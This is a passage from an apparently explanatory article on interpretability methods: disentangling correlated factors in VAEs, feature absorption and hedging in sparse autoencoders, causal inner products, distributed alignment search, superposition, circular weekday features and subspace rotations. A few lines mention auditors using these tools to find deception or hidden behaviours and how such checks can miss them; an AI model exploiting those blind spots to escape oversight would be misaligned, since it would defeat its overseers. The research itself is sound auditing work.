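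Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs) on seven sets of images. A VAE compresses each image into a few latent numbers, rebuilds the image from them, and pushes the latents towards a chosen distribution, usually independent Gaussians. The six methods they compared add different penalties to encourage separation. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. Most of the methods removed correlation from the latents as sampled in training, but this evidently wasn't enough to ensure separation.

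Those image sets had independent factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced correlations. They proved that if a model's latents are independent and the true factors are not, the model can match the data perfectly only by mixing the factors. For example, a model with separate, independent latents for height and foot length would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who don't appear in the data, so improving the fit works against keeping the two factors separate.

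Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models on each version of the data. Under strong correlation, the models typically used one latent for the joint trend and another for departures from it, much like PCA's sum and difference. The scores in the table measure how hard the correlated pair is to separate, and a higher score means the two are more mixed. The correlations in the headings are rough conversions from the spread they set.

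| Correlated pair | About 0.8 | About 0.4 | About 0.2 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D, where uncorrelated pairs had a median score of about 0.09, but modest on the other two datasets. At the weakest correlation, the models still separated the factors fairly well, whereas PCA would mix two features of equal variance at any correlation.

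### How sparse autoencoders mix nested concepts

An SAE can keep separate latents for politeness and formality and activate both whenever a text is both polite and formal. In small experiments with enough latents, SAEs learned correlated features correctly. They have trouble when one concept implies another, when they have too few latents, or when they can activate too few at once.

Feature absorption arises when one concept implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from four perpendicular features, one active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they occurred independently. They then made the second feature appear only with the first, just as "short" always occurs with "starts with S". The latent for the first feature stopped activating on inputs that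 contained both, and the output of the latent for the second feature combined both feature directions.

The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents two features that occur together. Suppose each feature adds a vector of length one and the two vectors are perpendicular. When both features are present, two separate latents have a total size of 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum has a size of √2, or about 1.41. Averaged over all inputs, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

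The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. In one of Google DeepMind's public SAEs, a latent seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The "short" latent's component in the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When the researchers removed that component, ablating the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling of the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

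An auditor could easily miss this. A latent might activate on many examples of deception and be labeled "deception", yet not activate on one kind because a more specific latent has absorbed it.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that better training would not remove the problem. Even in an ideal dictionary with the standard penalty, no latent can be active only when another is, unless the two point in the same direction. Ordinary correlation is less harmful, because correlated features can keep their own latents if the others still cover their full range of values whenever one is off. Politeness and formality would meet this condition, since some informal texts are as polite as any formal one, but "labrador" and "dog" would not.

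Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 Small on the kind of web text it was trained on and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent that detected French loan words in English text was active on so much French text that another latent never activated without it. A description written from ordinary English text may therefore fail on unusual inputs, where an auditor might well expect a hidden behaviour to appear.

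Extra latents create a different problem, because adding one for a combination of concepts can lower the penalty even if the network represents only the two parts. In the example where politeness and formality each appear in 5% of texts, a third latent for "polite and formal" would lower the average total size from 0.100 to 0.090. Dorrell notes that with unlimited latents, giving every data point its own latent would be optimal.

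### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Narrow SAEs have the opposite fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature appeared in 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it, a correlation of only about 0.13, the latent could pick up some of the second feature. When the percentages were reversed, it picked up a negative amount of the second feature.

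Squared error explains the mixing. If a latent is active whenever the first feature f₁ is, the vector that reduces the error most is the average difference between activations with and without f₁:

f₁ + (share of inputs with f₂ when f₁ is present − share when f₁ is absent) × f₂

This is f₁ + 0.1 f₂ in the first case and f₁ − 0.1 f₂ in the second. The latent's output includes an estimate of the missing feature, which is why the researchers call the problem hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty can remove the positive mixture, because that mixture makes the latent activate more often, but it does not remove the negative one.

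To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training. If an old latent contains part of a concept that had no latent of its own, the old latent's writing direction should shift once the concept gets its own latent. The old latents shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones at every width, and by far the most in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, a new latent for web-page style sheets changed an old latent for an HTML attribute used mainly to link them. Random directions are a rather weak baseline, because training may move all latents mainly within the high-variance parts of activation space, but larger shifts in narrower SAEs are what we would expect from hedging.

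Changing an SAE's width therefore can't fix both problems, because absorption gets worse in wide SAEs and hedging gets worse in narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first few latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, as a narrow SAE does, so hedging increases. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the narrow levels somewhat less weight in training improved sparse probing, so a compromise can help, though it doesn't eliminate either problem.

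An SAE can also mix correlated features when it is allowed too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so an average input contained two. The first feature correlated with the other four. An SAE allowed two active latents on average learned every feature. Another SAE started from the correct answer but was allowed only 1.8, and training mixed the first feature into the latents for the other four. When the correlations were negative, those latents acquired negative amounts of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature because the two seldom occur together.

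In a larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, the researchers limited the SAE to five active latents. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so choosing by reconstruction error would favor the SAE over the correct dictionary. Raising the limit to 11 later in training did not fully repair the latents, but starting with a limit above 11 and lowering it to 11 worked.

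No one knows the right number of active latents for a language model. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing worked best with about 200, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. *A is for Absorption* reports that Gemma's first-letter latents were most accurate with about 25 to 50 active in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Both results could be right if the best number differs between concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

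*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined these problems in a larger simulation, generating activations with 768 coordinates from 16,384 known features, including correlated and nested ones. It scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. The best type of SAE scored about 0.88. Stronger correlations between features raised the share of variance that SAEs explained but slightly lowered F1, so the SAEs seemed to use correlation to compress better.

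Every feature in that simulation is a straight direction, so more complicated geometry cannot be the explanation. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, but the researchers chose that ratio because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents. Simple classifiers trained with labels on the same activations reached an F1 of 0.974, so the information was available along single directions, and the SAEs had not found all of them.

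### How much supervision is enough?

Labels can also help correct a model's axes after training. Träuble and colleagues took the two mixed latents from each Shapes3D model and used linear regression to predict object size and viewing angle from them. With 100 labelled images, the score for the strongly correlated pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only slightly more, to 0.15. This method works when the two latents together encode both factors and nothing else. It often fails if the factors are mixed across more than two latents or if a factor, such as colour, has no natural order.

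They also tried weaker help, showing models pairs of images that differed in one factor without saying which. Models trained this way often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs preserved the correlation in the data. An auditor could likewise write pairs of texts that differ in only one way. However, these experiments used simple images, and it's harder to change only one thing about a paragraph than about a picture of a cube.

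Concept whitening also uses labels, but it requires uncorrelated coordinates. If politeness and formality correlate in the data, its axes for them cannot both match the concepts exactly.

### Using the vocabulary to set the angles

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch took another approach in 2024, using a language model's vocabulary to decide which directions count as perpendicular. At its last step, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and it assigns the highest probabilities to the tokens with the largest dot products. The vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" gives a direction a for male versus female. The vector for "roi" minus the vector for "king" gives a direction b for English versus French. A writer can change either property without changing the other, so they call such concepts causally separable.

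Under the ordinary dot product, a and b need not be perpendicular. The causal inner product replaces aᵀb with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary vectors. The aim is for separable concepts to have an inner product of zero.

This is whitening again, since aᵀC⁻¹b is the dot product of a and b after whitening the vocabulary vectors. The data is different, though. Each token counts once, however common it is, so how often two concepts occur together in running text no longer matters.

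An auditor can also use the inner product to change one concept without changing the other. Adding C⁻¹a to the final activation raises the model's preference for "queen" over "king" by aᵀC⁻¹a, which is positive. It changes the preference for "roi" over "king" by bᵀC⁻¹a, which is zero if the method has worked. So the direction for reading gender, a, again differs from the direction for writing it, C⁻¹a. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), this link between the two directions lets the inner product unify three definitions of a linear concept, including the one based on probes.

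Ordinary angles can also change when the model's predictions don't. If an engineer stretched all the vocabulary vectors in one direction and compressed the final activations to match, the predictions would not change, but the angle between a and b could. The causal inner product, aᵀC⁻¹b, would stay the same because C changes along with the vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that a claim such as "these two concepts are perpendicular" should state which representations it treats as equivalent. Otherwise, the claim may describe only a choice of units.

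The method's weak point is that the formula for C⁻¹ assumes separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary. If formal words were more likely to be polite, C would contain that correlation, and the method would repeat the mistake from the start of this section. If two concepts had a correlation of 0.3 across the vocabulary and their directions were truly perpendicular, the method would give an angle of 107 degrees between them.

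An auditor can compute C from the vocabulary vectors alone, but needs matched pairs of words to find a concept's direction. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the original method handles only binary concepts that single tokens can distinguish. It can therefore handle gender and language but not flattery, because no pair of tokens differs only in whether the model is flattering its user.

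### Finding axes by swapping activations

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), chooses axes by their effect on the network's behavior. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm with named variables that the network might be following. DAS then looks for a rotation of the activations in which a few coordinates play the role of one variable.

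It tests a candidate rotation by swapping. The network processes a base input and a source input, which give activations h_base and h_source at the chosen layer. If the rows of R are the axes assigned to the variable, the program replaces the base activation with

h_new = h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

This gives the base activation the source's values on those axes and changes nothing else. The network then finishes its computation from h_new. If the axes hold the variable, the output should match what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. DAS adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs match as often as possible. The share of successful swaps is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every swap had the predicted effect.

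Swapping lets a researcher test politeness separately from formality when the two are correlated, even if rude, formal texts are rare in the data. For example, a base text might be polite and formal, with features (1, 1), and a source text rude and informal, with features (−1, −1). Swapping along the politeness axis gives (−1, 1), so the network should respond as if to a rude but formal text. Swapping along the first principal axis gives (−1, −1), which changes formality too, so the researcher can detect the error.

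Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two items are equal and one on whether one word's meaning implies another's. In the second, they could break the representation of the relation down into representations of the individual words. A perfect score therefore does not show that a subspace holds an indivisible concept. The original method also requires the researcher to try different subspace sizes by hand. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size.

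*RAVEL* (2024), the source of the test that SAEBench borrowed, compares five families of such methods on Llama 2 7B, including PCA, SAEs and DAS. A city's country and language nearly always go together, so trying to change one without the other tests for this problem. The best results came from a version of DAS trained on several attributes at once to change the chosen attribute and leave the others alone.

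That is good evidence that the model has subspaces in which country and language are at least partly separable. But the comparison favors DAS, which trains on the same kind of swap used in the test, while PCA and SAEs learn their directions without any information about the attributes.

DAS can also succeed with a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one coordinate records politeness but no later layer uses it, while a second is zero for all ordinary texts but would change the output if it moved. A polite text has the values (1, 0) and a rude one (−1, 0). Replacing the polite text's component along the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707) with the rude text's turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The second coordinate has moved, so the output may change as the algorithm predicts, even though the network normally uses neither coordinate to handle politeness. DAS can select this direction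 because it searches for any direction whose swaps produce the predicted output.

The activation (0, −1) is also unlike anything the network produces by itself. This is a general risk when researchers edit activations, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. Researchers can test whether the chosen axes still work on new kinds of input, and compare the edited activations with natural ones.

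DAS requires more prior knowledge than any other method here. The researcher has to supply a variable, pairs of inputs that differ in it, and a prediction of how the output should change.

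## What if there are more concepts than dimensions?

Labels and swapping experiments can find good axes for a few chosen concepts, but a change of basis cannot give every concept its own axis if there are more concepts than dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, while the model's vocabulary alone has about 256,000 entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, also need more than one axis.

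### Three features in a plane

Suppose that a layer computes only two numbers and uses them for three features: French text, sport and computer code. Each feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. The writing directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), sport = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87)

An axis that measured French alone would have to be perpendicular to both the sport and the code directions. No direction in a plane is perpendicular to both, so every axis responds to at least two of the three features, whichever basis we choose.

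The usual statistics don't help choose a rotation either. If the features are independent and equally common, the two coordinates are already uncorrelated with equal variance, so PCA can't single out a rotation. Excess kurtosis is also the same along every axis.

The features are still easy to recover if they are rare. If only French is present, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the negative values, leaving only French. When two features are present, sparse coding can recover them by finding the non-negative amounts of the three features that rebuild the activation with the smallest total. This fails only when all three are present, because their vectors then cancel to zero, as if no feature were present. If each feature appears independently in 5% of texts, all three appear together in one text in 8,000.

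Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found such arrangements in small trained networks. Each network compressed a list of features x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilt the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For three equally common and important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above. With five features of unequal importance that were always active, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

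These networks showed that superposition can occur, although Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this would carry over to real models. Superposition became the standard explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but researchers now dispute that explanation.

### How correlated features share the space

The toy networks arranged features according to whether they occurred together. Features that always appeared together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and lay side by side if there wasn't. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions, so that the ReLU could remove the interference between them.

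When the network had even less room, or the features were active more often, it merged correlated pairs, keeping the sum of the two features (their leading principal component) and discarding the difference. In one experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network kept all six features separate when each was active in up to about 5% of inputs, but merged every pair at 25% or more. An auditor could not separate a merged pair with any basis or dictionary, because the activation no longer contains the difference.

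When ten dimensions held two groups of ten features, and the features within each group occurred together, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. Inputs that use only one group therefore have almost no superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA might be justified on such a subset. This may partly explain why PCA works better on a narrow dataset, like the one used for the Assistant Axis, than on general text.

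Real text has richer correlations than pairs and groups. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Its estimate for word i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + sum over other words j of (wᵢᵀwⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the direction for word i. In the triangle, the middle term is only interference. Here it can be evidence. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so the presence of one raises the estimate for the other, usually correctly. For "Beatles", the estimate was better in 81% of the passages containing the word than when the network received that word alone.

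Training often favours this arrangement because it keeps the weights small. If each of V words gets its own direction of length one, the squared weights add up to about V, while projecting the words onto their top m principal components brings the total down to m. Prieto and colleagues found that the overlap was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as training for language models commonly does. Overlapping directions therefore don't always mean that a network has squeezed unrelated concepts together.

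Correlations may also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between features in toy networks trained from different starting points. With uncorrelated inputs, the patterns of angles in different networks had a correlation of only about 0.17. With correlations across all the inputs, the figure was between 0.80 and 0.92.

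### What an overcomplete dictionary costs

If a layer uses three directions in a plane, a method that looks for only two can't find them all, but one that looks for three might. Researchers adopted overcomplete dictionaries, and SAEs in particular, for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the hope that only a few of the many features are active on each token, so that a sparse code can represent the activation. But an overcomplete dictionary lacks three useful properties of a change of basis.

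An SAE does not reconstruct each activation exactly, and an auditor who examines only its latents cannot tell whether the missing part matters.

The answer is also no longer unique. In the triangle, adding the same amount of all three features doesn't change the activation, so infinitely many codes fit it exactly, and we can choose one only by preferring sparse codes. An SAE must also learn the directions, and different training runs learn different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Standard ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones.

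Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's latents have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from chance differences between runs, which more data would not remove.

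The unstable latents may still lie in reproducible subspaces. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which such latents carried little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, but clustered in small subspaces that recurred between runs. If so, SAEs from different runs learn the same subspaces but different axes within them, much as whitening fixes the covariance but leaves the rotation undetermined.

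A dictionary also lacks a natural size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the writing directions of a first. The latents of a large SAE often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, but the smaller SAEs were missing features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports an extreme case in which SAEs split an attribute with only two values into ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small, mostly separate set of examples and had no clear meaning of its own. Similar latents reappeared with other starting weights and other data more often than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just noise.

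*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to a penalty that scores each input separately, so training does not push an SAE to use the same latent for the same concept each time. The paper adds a term that compares latents across a batch of inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. No fix of this kind can separate two features that always occur together, because the activations are the same whether they contain two features or one.

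### Concepts that need a plane

A repeating cycle, like the phase of the stripes in the vision experiments, does not fit on a single axis. Suppose the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at angle 0 and each day at coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). On the first axis, Monday scores 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. An auditor reading this axis alone could identify only Monday.

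If all seven days are equally common, both coordinates average zero, and their covariance is

average of cos θ sin θ = average of ½ sin 2θ = 0

So the two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are uncorrelated but far from independent, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. If the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

Rotating the axes by an angle φ only replaces θ with θ − φ, so the same problem occurs at every angle. The variance is ½ along every axis, so PCA can't single one out. The excess kurtosis is always −1.5, so an ICA program that uses kurtosis can't either. No pair of perpendicular axes is independent on the circle, whereas every pair is independent in the case with two equal Gaussians.

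In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so they measured the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations, and the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

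To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar writing directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. This revealed circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two measures. The ranking helps narrow a search, but several high-scoring groups had no clear interpretation.

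Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a circle within the top five principal components at the token for the starting day, moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore holds nearly all the information about the starting day that the models use to answer.

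A model can represent days on a circle without counting them by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The circle for the answer became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared in layer 18. The sums also lie partly on circles, but with periods such as 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars.

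The circle may not be continuous either. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late" towards Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts, but found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that Llama-3.1-8B predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days did not fill the gap, because their activations moved towards the centre of the circle while staying close to one day's direction.

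The gaps between days therefore seem to be empty, so an auditor shouldn't read a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as "Monday evening". Weekdays are discrete, though, and continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might behave differently. In the same experiment, 99.8% of the variation with clock time lay outside the weekday plane, so a rotation could separate the day from the hour if it kept that plane intact.

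These circles probably come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them. A co-occurrence table with this symmetry has eigenvectors that come in cosine and sine pairs with equal eigenvalues, so the leading principal components of the month vectors trace a circle. The circle remained when they removed the month-to-month entries from the table, because seasonal words such as "ski" contain the same information. PCA can therefore find the right plane for a cycle, but the equal eigenvalues give it no way to choose axes within that plane.

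An SAE could represent a circle with a few latents that span the plane, but sparsity favors a latent for each day, since only one then needs to be active at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that real SAEs mix the two solutions, with some latents covering a small stretch of a curve and others covering much more. They suggest that this helps explain why different training runs learn different latents, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well.

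### Rotating into subspaces instead of single axes

One response is to keep the rotation but no longer require each axis to be meaningful by itself. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) rotate the activations and divide the new coordinates into blocks, making the blocks as independent of each other as possible. A block can contain a circular feature or many features in superposition.

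Their method is called neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). For each activation and each block, the program looks for the closest other activation, using only the coordinates in that block. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise

average over activations of (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_S)

where d_s is the distance to the nearest neighbour within block s, and S is the number of blocks.

To see why this works, we can add a third coordinate for formality to the plane that holds French, sport and code. If at most one of those three features is present at a time and its strength varies, the plane's activations lie along three lines, so each activation has close neighbours. The activations in a block that combined formality with one direction from the plane would spread over an area, with larger gaps between them.

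The objective also has a connection to ICA. Total correlation, a measure of dependence among several blocks, is

total correlation = sum of the blocks' entropies − entropy of the whole activation

A rotation does not change the last term, and short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy, so reducing those distances tends to reduce the dependence. If each block had one coordinate, this would be close to ICA's goal. Unlike ICA, NDM does not whiten the activations first, so its blocks must be perpendicular in the original activation space.

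The program starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two whenever their estimated mutual information, relative to their size, stays above a threshold. This avoids putting dependent concepts in separate blocks. The two coordinates of a weekday circle should end up in the same block, and so might politeness and formality if they were strongly correlated. The auditor would still have to tell those two concepts apart within the block.

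Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on toy networks with known features. In one, 12 dimensions held two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature from each group active at a time. The network stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, and NDM recovered these subspaces almost perfectly from the activations alone.

For GPT-2 Small, they ran five tests on information that earlier research had located in the model, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. They swapped one block at a time between prompts and measured how much the output changed. If a block corresponds to one variable, nearly all the effect should come from that block. They measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every block has the same effect and close to 1 when one block has nearly all of it. They considered scores above 0.6 satisfactory. The table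 shows the average scores across the five tests with the effects unadjusted, divided by block size, and divided by block variance.

| Method | Unadjusted | By size | By variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Grouped SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| PCA, leading axes in the smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| PCA, leading axes in the largest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
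| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Original coordinates | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

NDM is clearly better than PCA, but its lead over grouped SAE latents comes almost entirely from the adjusted scores. The comparison also favours NDM somewhat, because Huang and Hahn tuned its settings on these tests and gave the other methods NDM's block sizes.

The blocks were often easy to describe. For the word "a" in one passage, four blocks from the same layer held the word itself, its position in the text (about 118), the previous word ("under") and the topic (licences and permission). Each of these blocks held the same kind of information for other words too. Some small blocks had no clear interpretation.

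Huang and Hahn also tested larger models with passages that contradict what the models had learned, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the passage about 60% of the time. When they replaced the values in one block of 256 coordinates with values from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge, it followed the passage every time. Another block, of 64 coordinates, affected copying from the passage but not recall. They found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B. An auditor might want to know whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. NDM found these blocks without labels, but the researchers needed carefully designed prompts to discover what the blocks did.

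Theory gives some reason to expect perpendicular subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that a transformer will represent each factor behind its data in its own perpendicular subspace if the factors are conditionally independent. Many concepts in text are not conditionally independent, and Huang and Hahn name the assumption of perpendicular subspaces as one possible reason they could not interpret some blocks.

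The blocks are also coarse. In language models they started at 32 dimensions, far more than the two for days of the week or the one for sentiment. A block for the current word has to hold thousands of words in superposition. Huang and Hahn expect that more computing power would allow finer divisions.

Bhalla and colleagues work in the opposite direction, grouping SAE latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. This recovered the known curves in artificial data and found both familiar and new ones in a language model. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did, could miss some of these curves. But many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups unreliable, and Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a stopgap until someone designs a dictionary whose basic units are curves and subspaces.

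## Are the model's own neurons a better basis?

An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, and its latents depend partly on its random starting weights. A transformer's neurons avoid both problems. Each neuron adds its value times one fixed vector to the residual stream, and these contributions sum exactly to the MLP layer's output. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons per layer but only 2,304 residual stream coordinates, so its neurons already form an overcomplete dictionary. Several papers from 2026 argue that most researchers gave up too early on interpreting neurons one at a time.

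### Why a nonlinearity fixes the axes

An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream x by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix:

h = σ(W_in x)

output = W_out h

The entries of h are the neurons. An engineer can rotate the stream and adjust W_in to match, but this doesn't work inside the layer. If a = W_in x, then for almost every rotation Q

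σ(Qa) ≠ Qσ(a)

For example, let σ be a ReLU and a = (1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). If the engineer first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, a becomes (0, −1.41) and the ReLU returns (0, 0). No later matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (1, 0). The only rotations that give the same result before or after a ReLU are those that merely reorder the neurons.

Researchers call coordinates like these a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a basis that the architecture encourages features to align with, because some of its operations would have a different effect if the basis were rotated. A ReLU can remove weak interference from a feature that has its own neuron, but it distorts a feature spread over ten neurons because it cuts off each part at a different point.

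This is a reason to expect features to align with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could store perpendicular features at an angle to its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, even if the layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Rotating h after the nonlinearity would separate those features, so experiments are needed to find out whether neurons need a rotation.

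### The uneven residual stream

In theory, no coordinate of the residual stream should matter more than any other, but in practice their scales differ widely. In 2023, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why. According to Caples and Neuhaus, Elhage's team ruled out several possible causes, leaving Adam, the optimiser that most language models use in training, as the remaining candidate.

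Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 1). Adam's first step changes both weights equally, in the direction (1, 1). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (7.8, −6.4) and Adam's step is (1, −1), which is (1.4, 0) in the original axes. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect what a network learns, even though an engineer can freely rotate the stream after training.

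Uneven scales don't make the coordinates readable, though, as their poor results in sparse probing suggest.

### Circuits built from neurons

If neuron axes are special, a behaviour should depend on fewer neurons than coordinates of some other kind. Arora and colleagues tested this by looking for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a subject–verb agreement task, where the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", not "has".

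They estimated how much each unit mattered from 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones. On 40 new pairs, they replaced every other unit with its average value and measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with the full model − m with no units)

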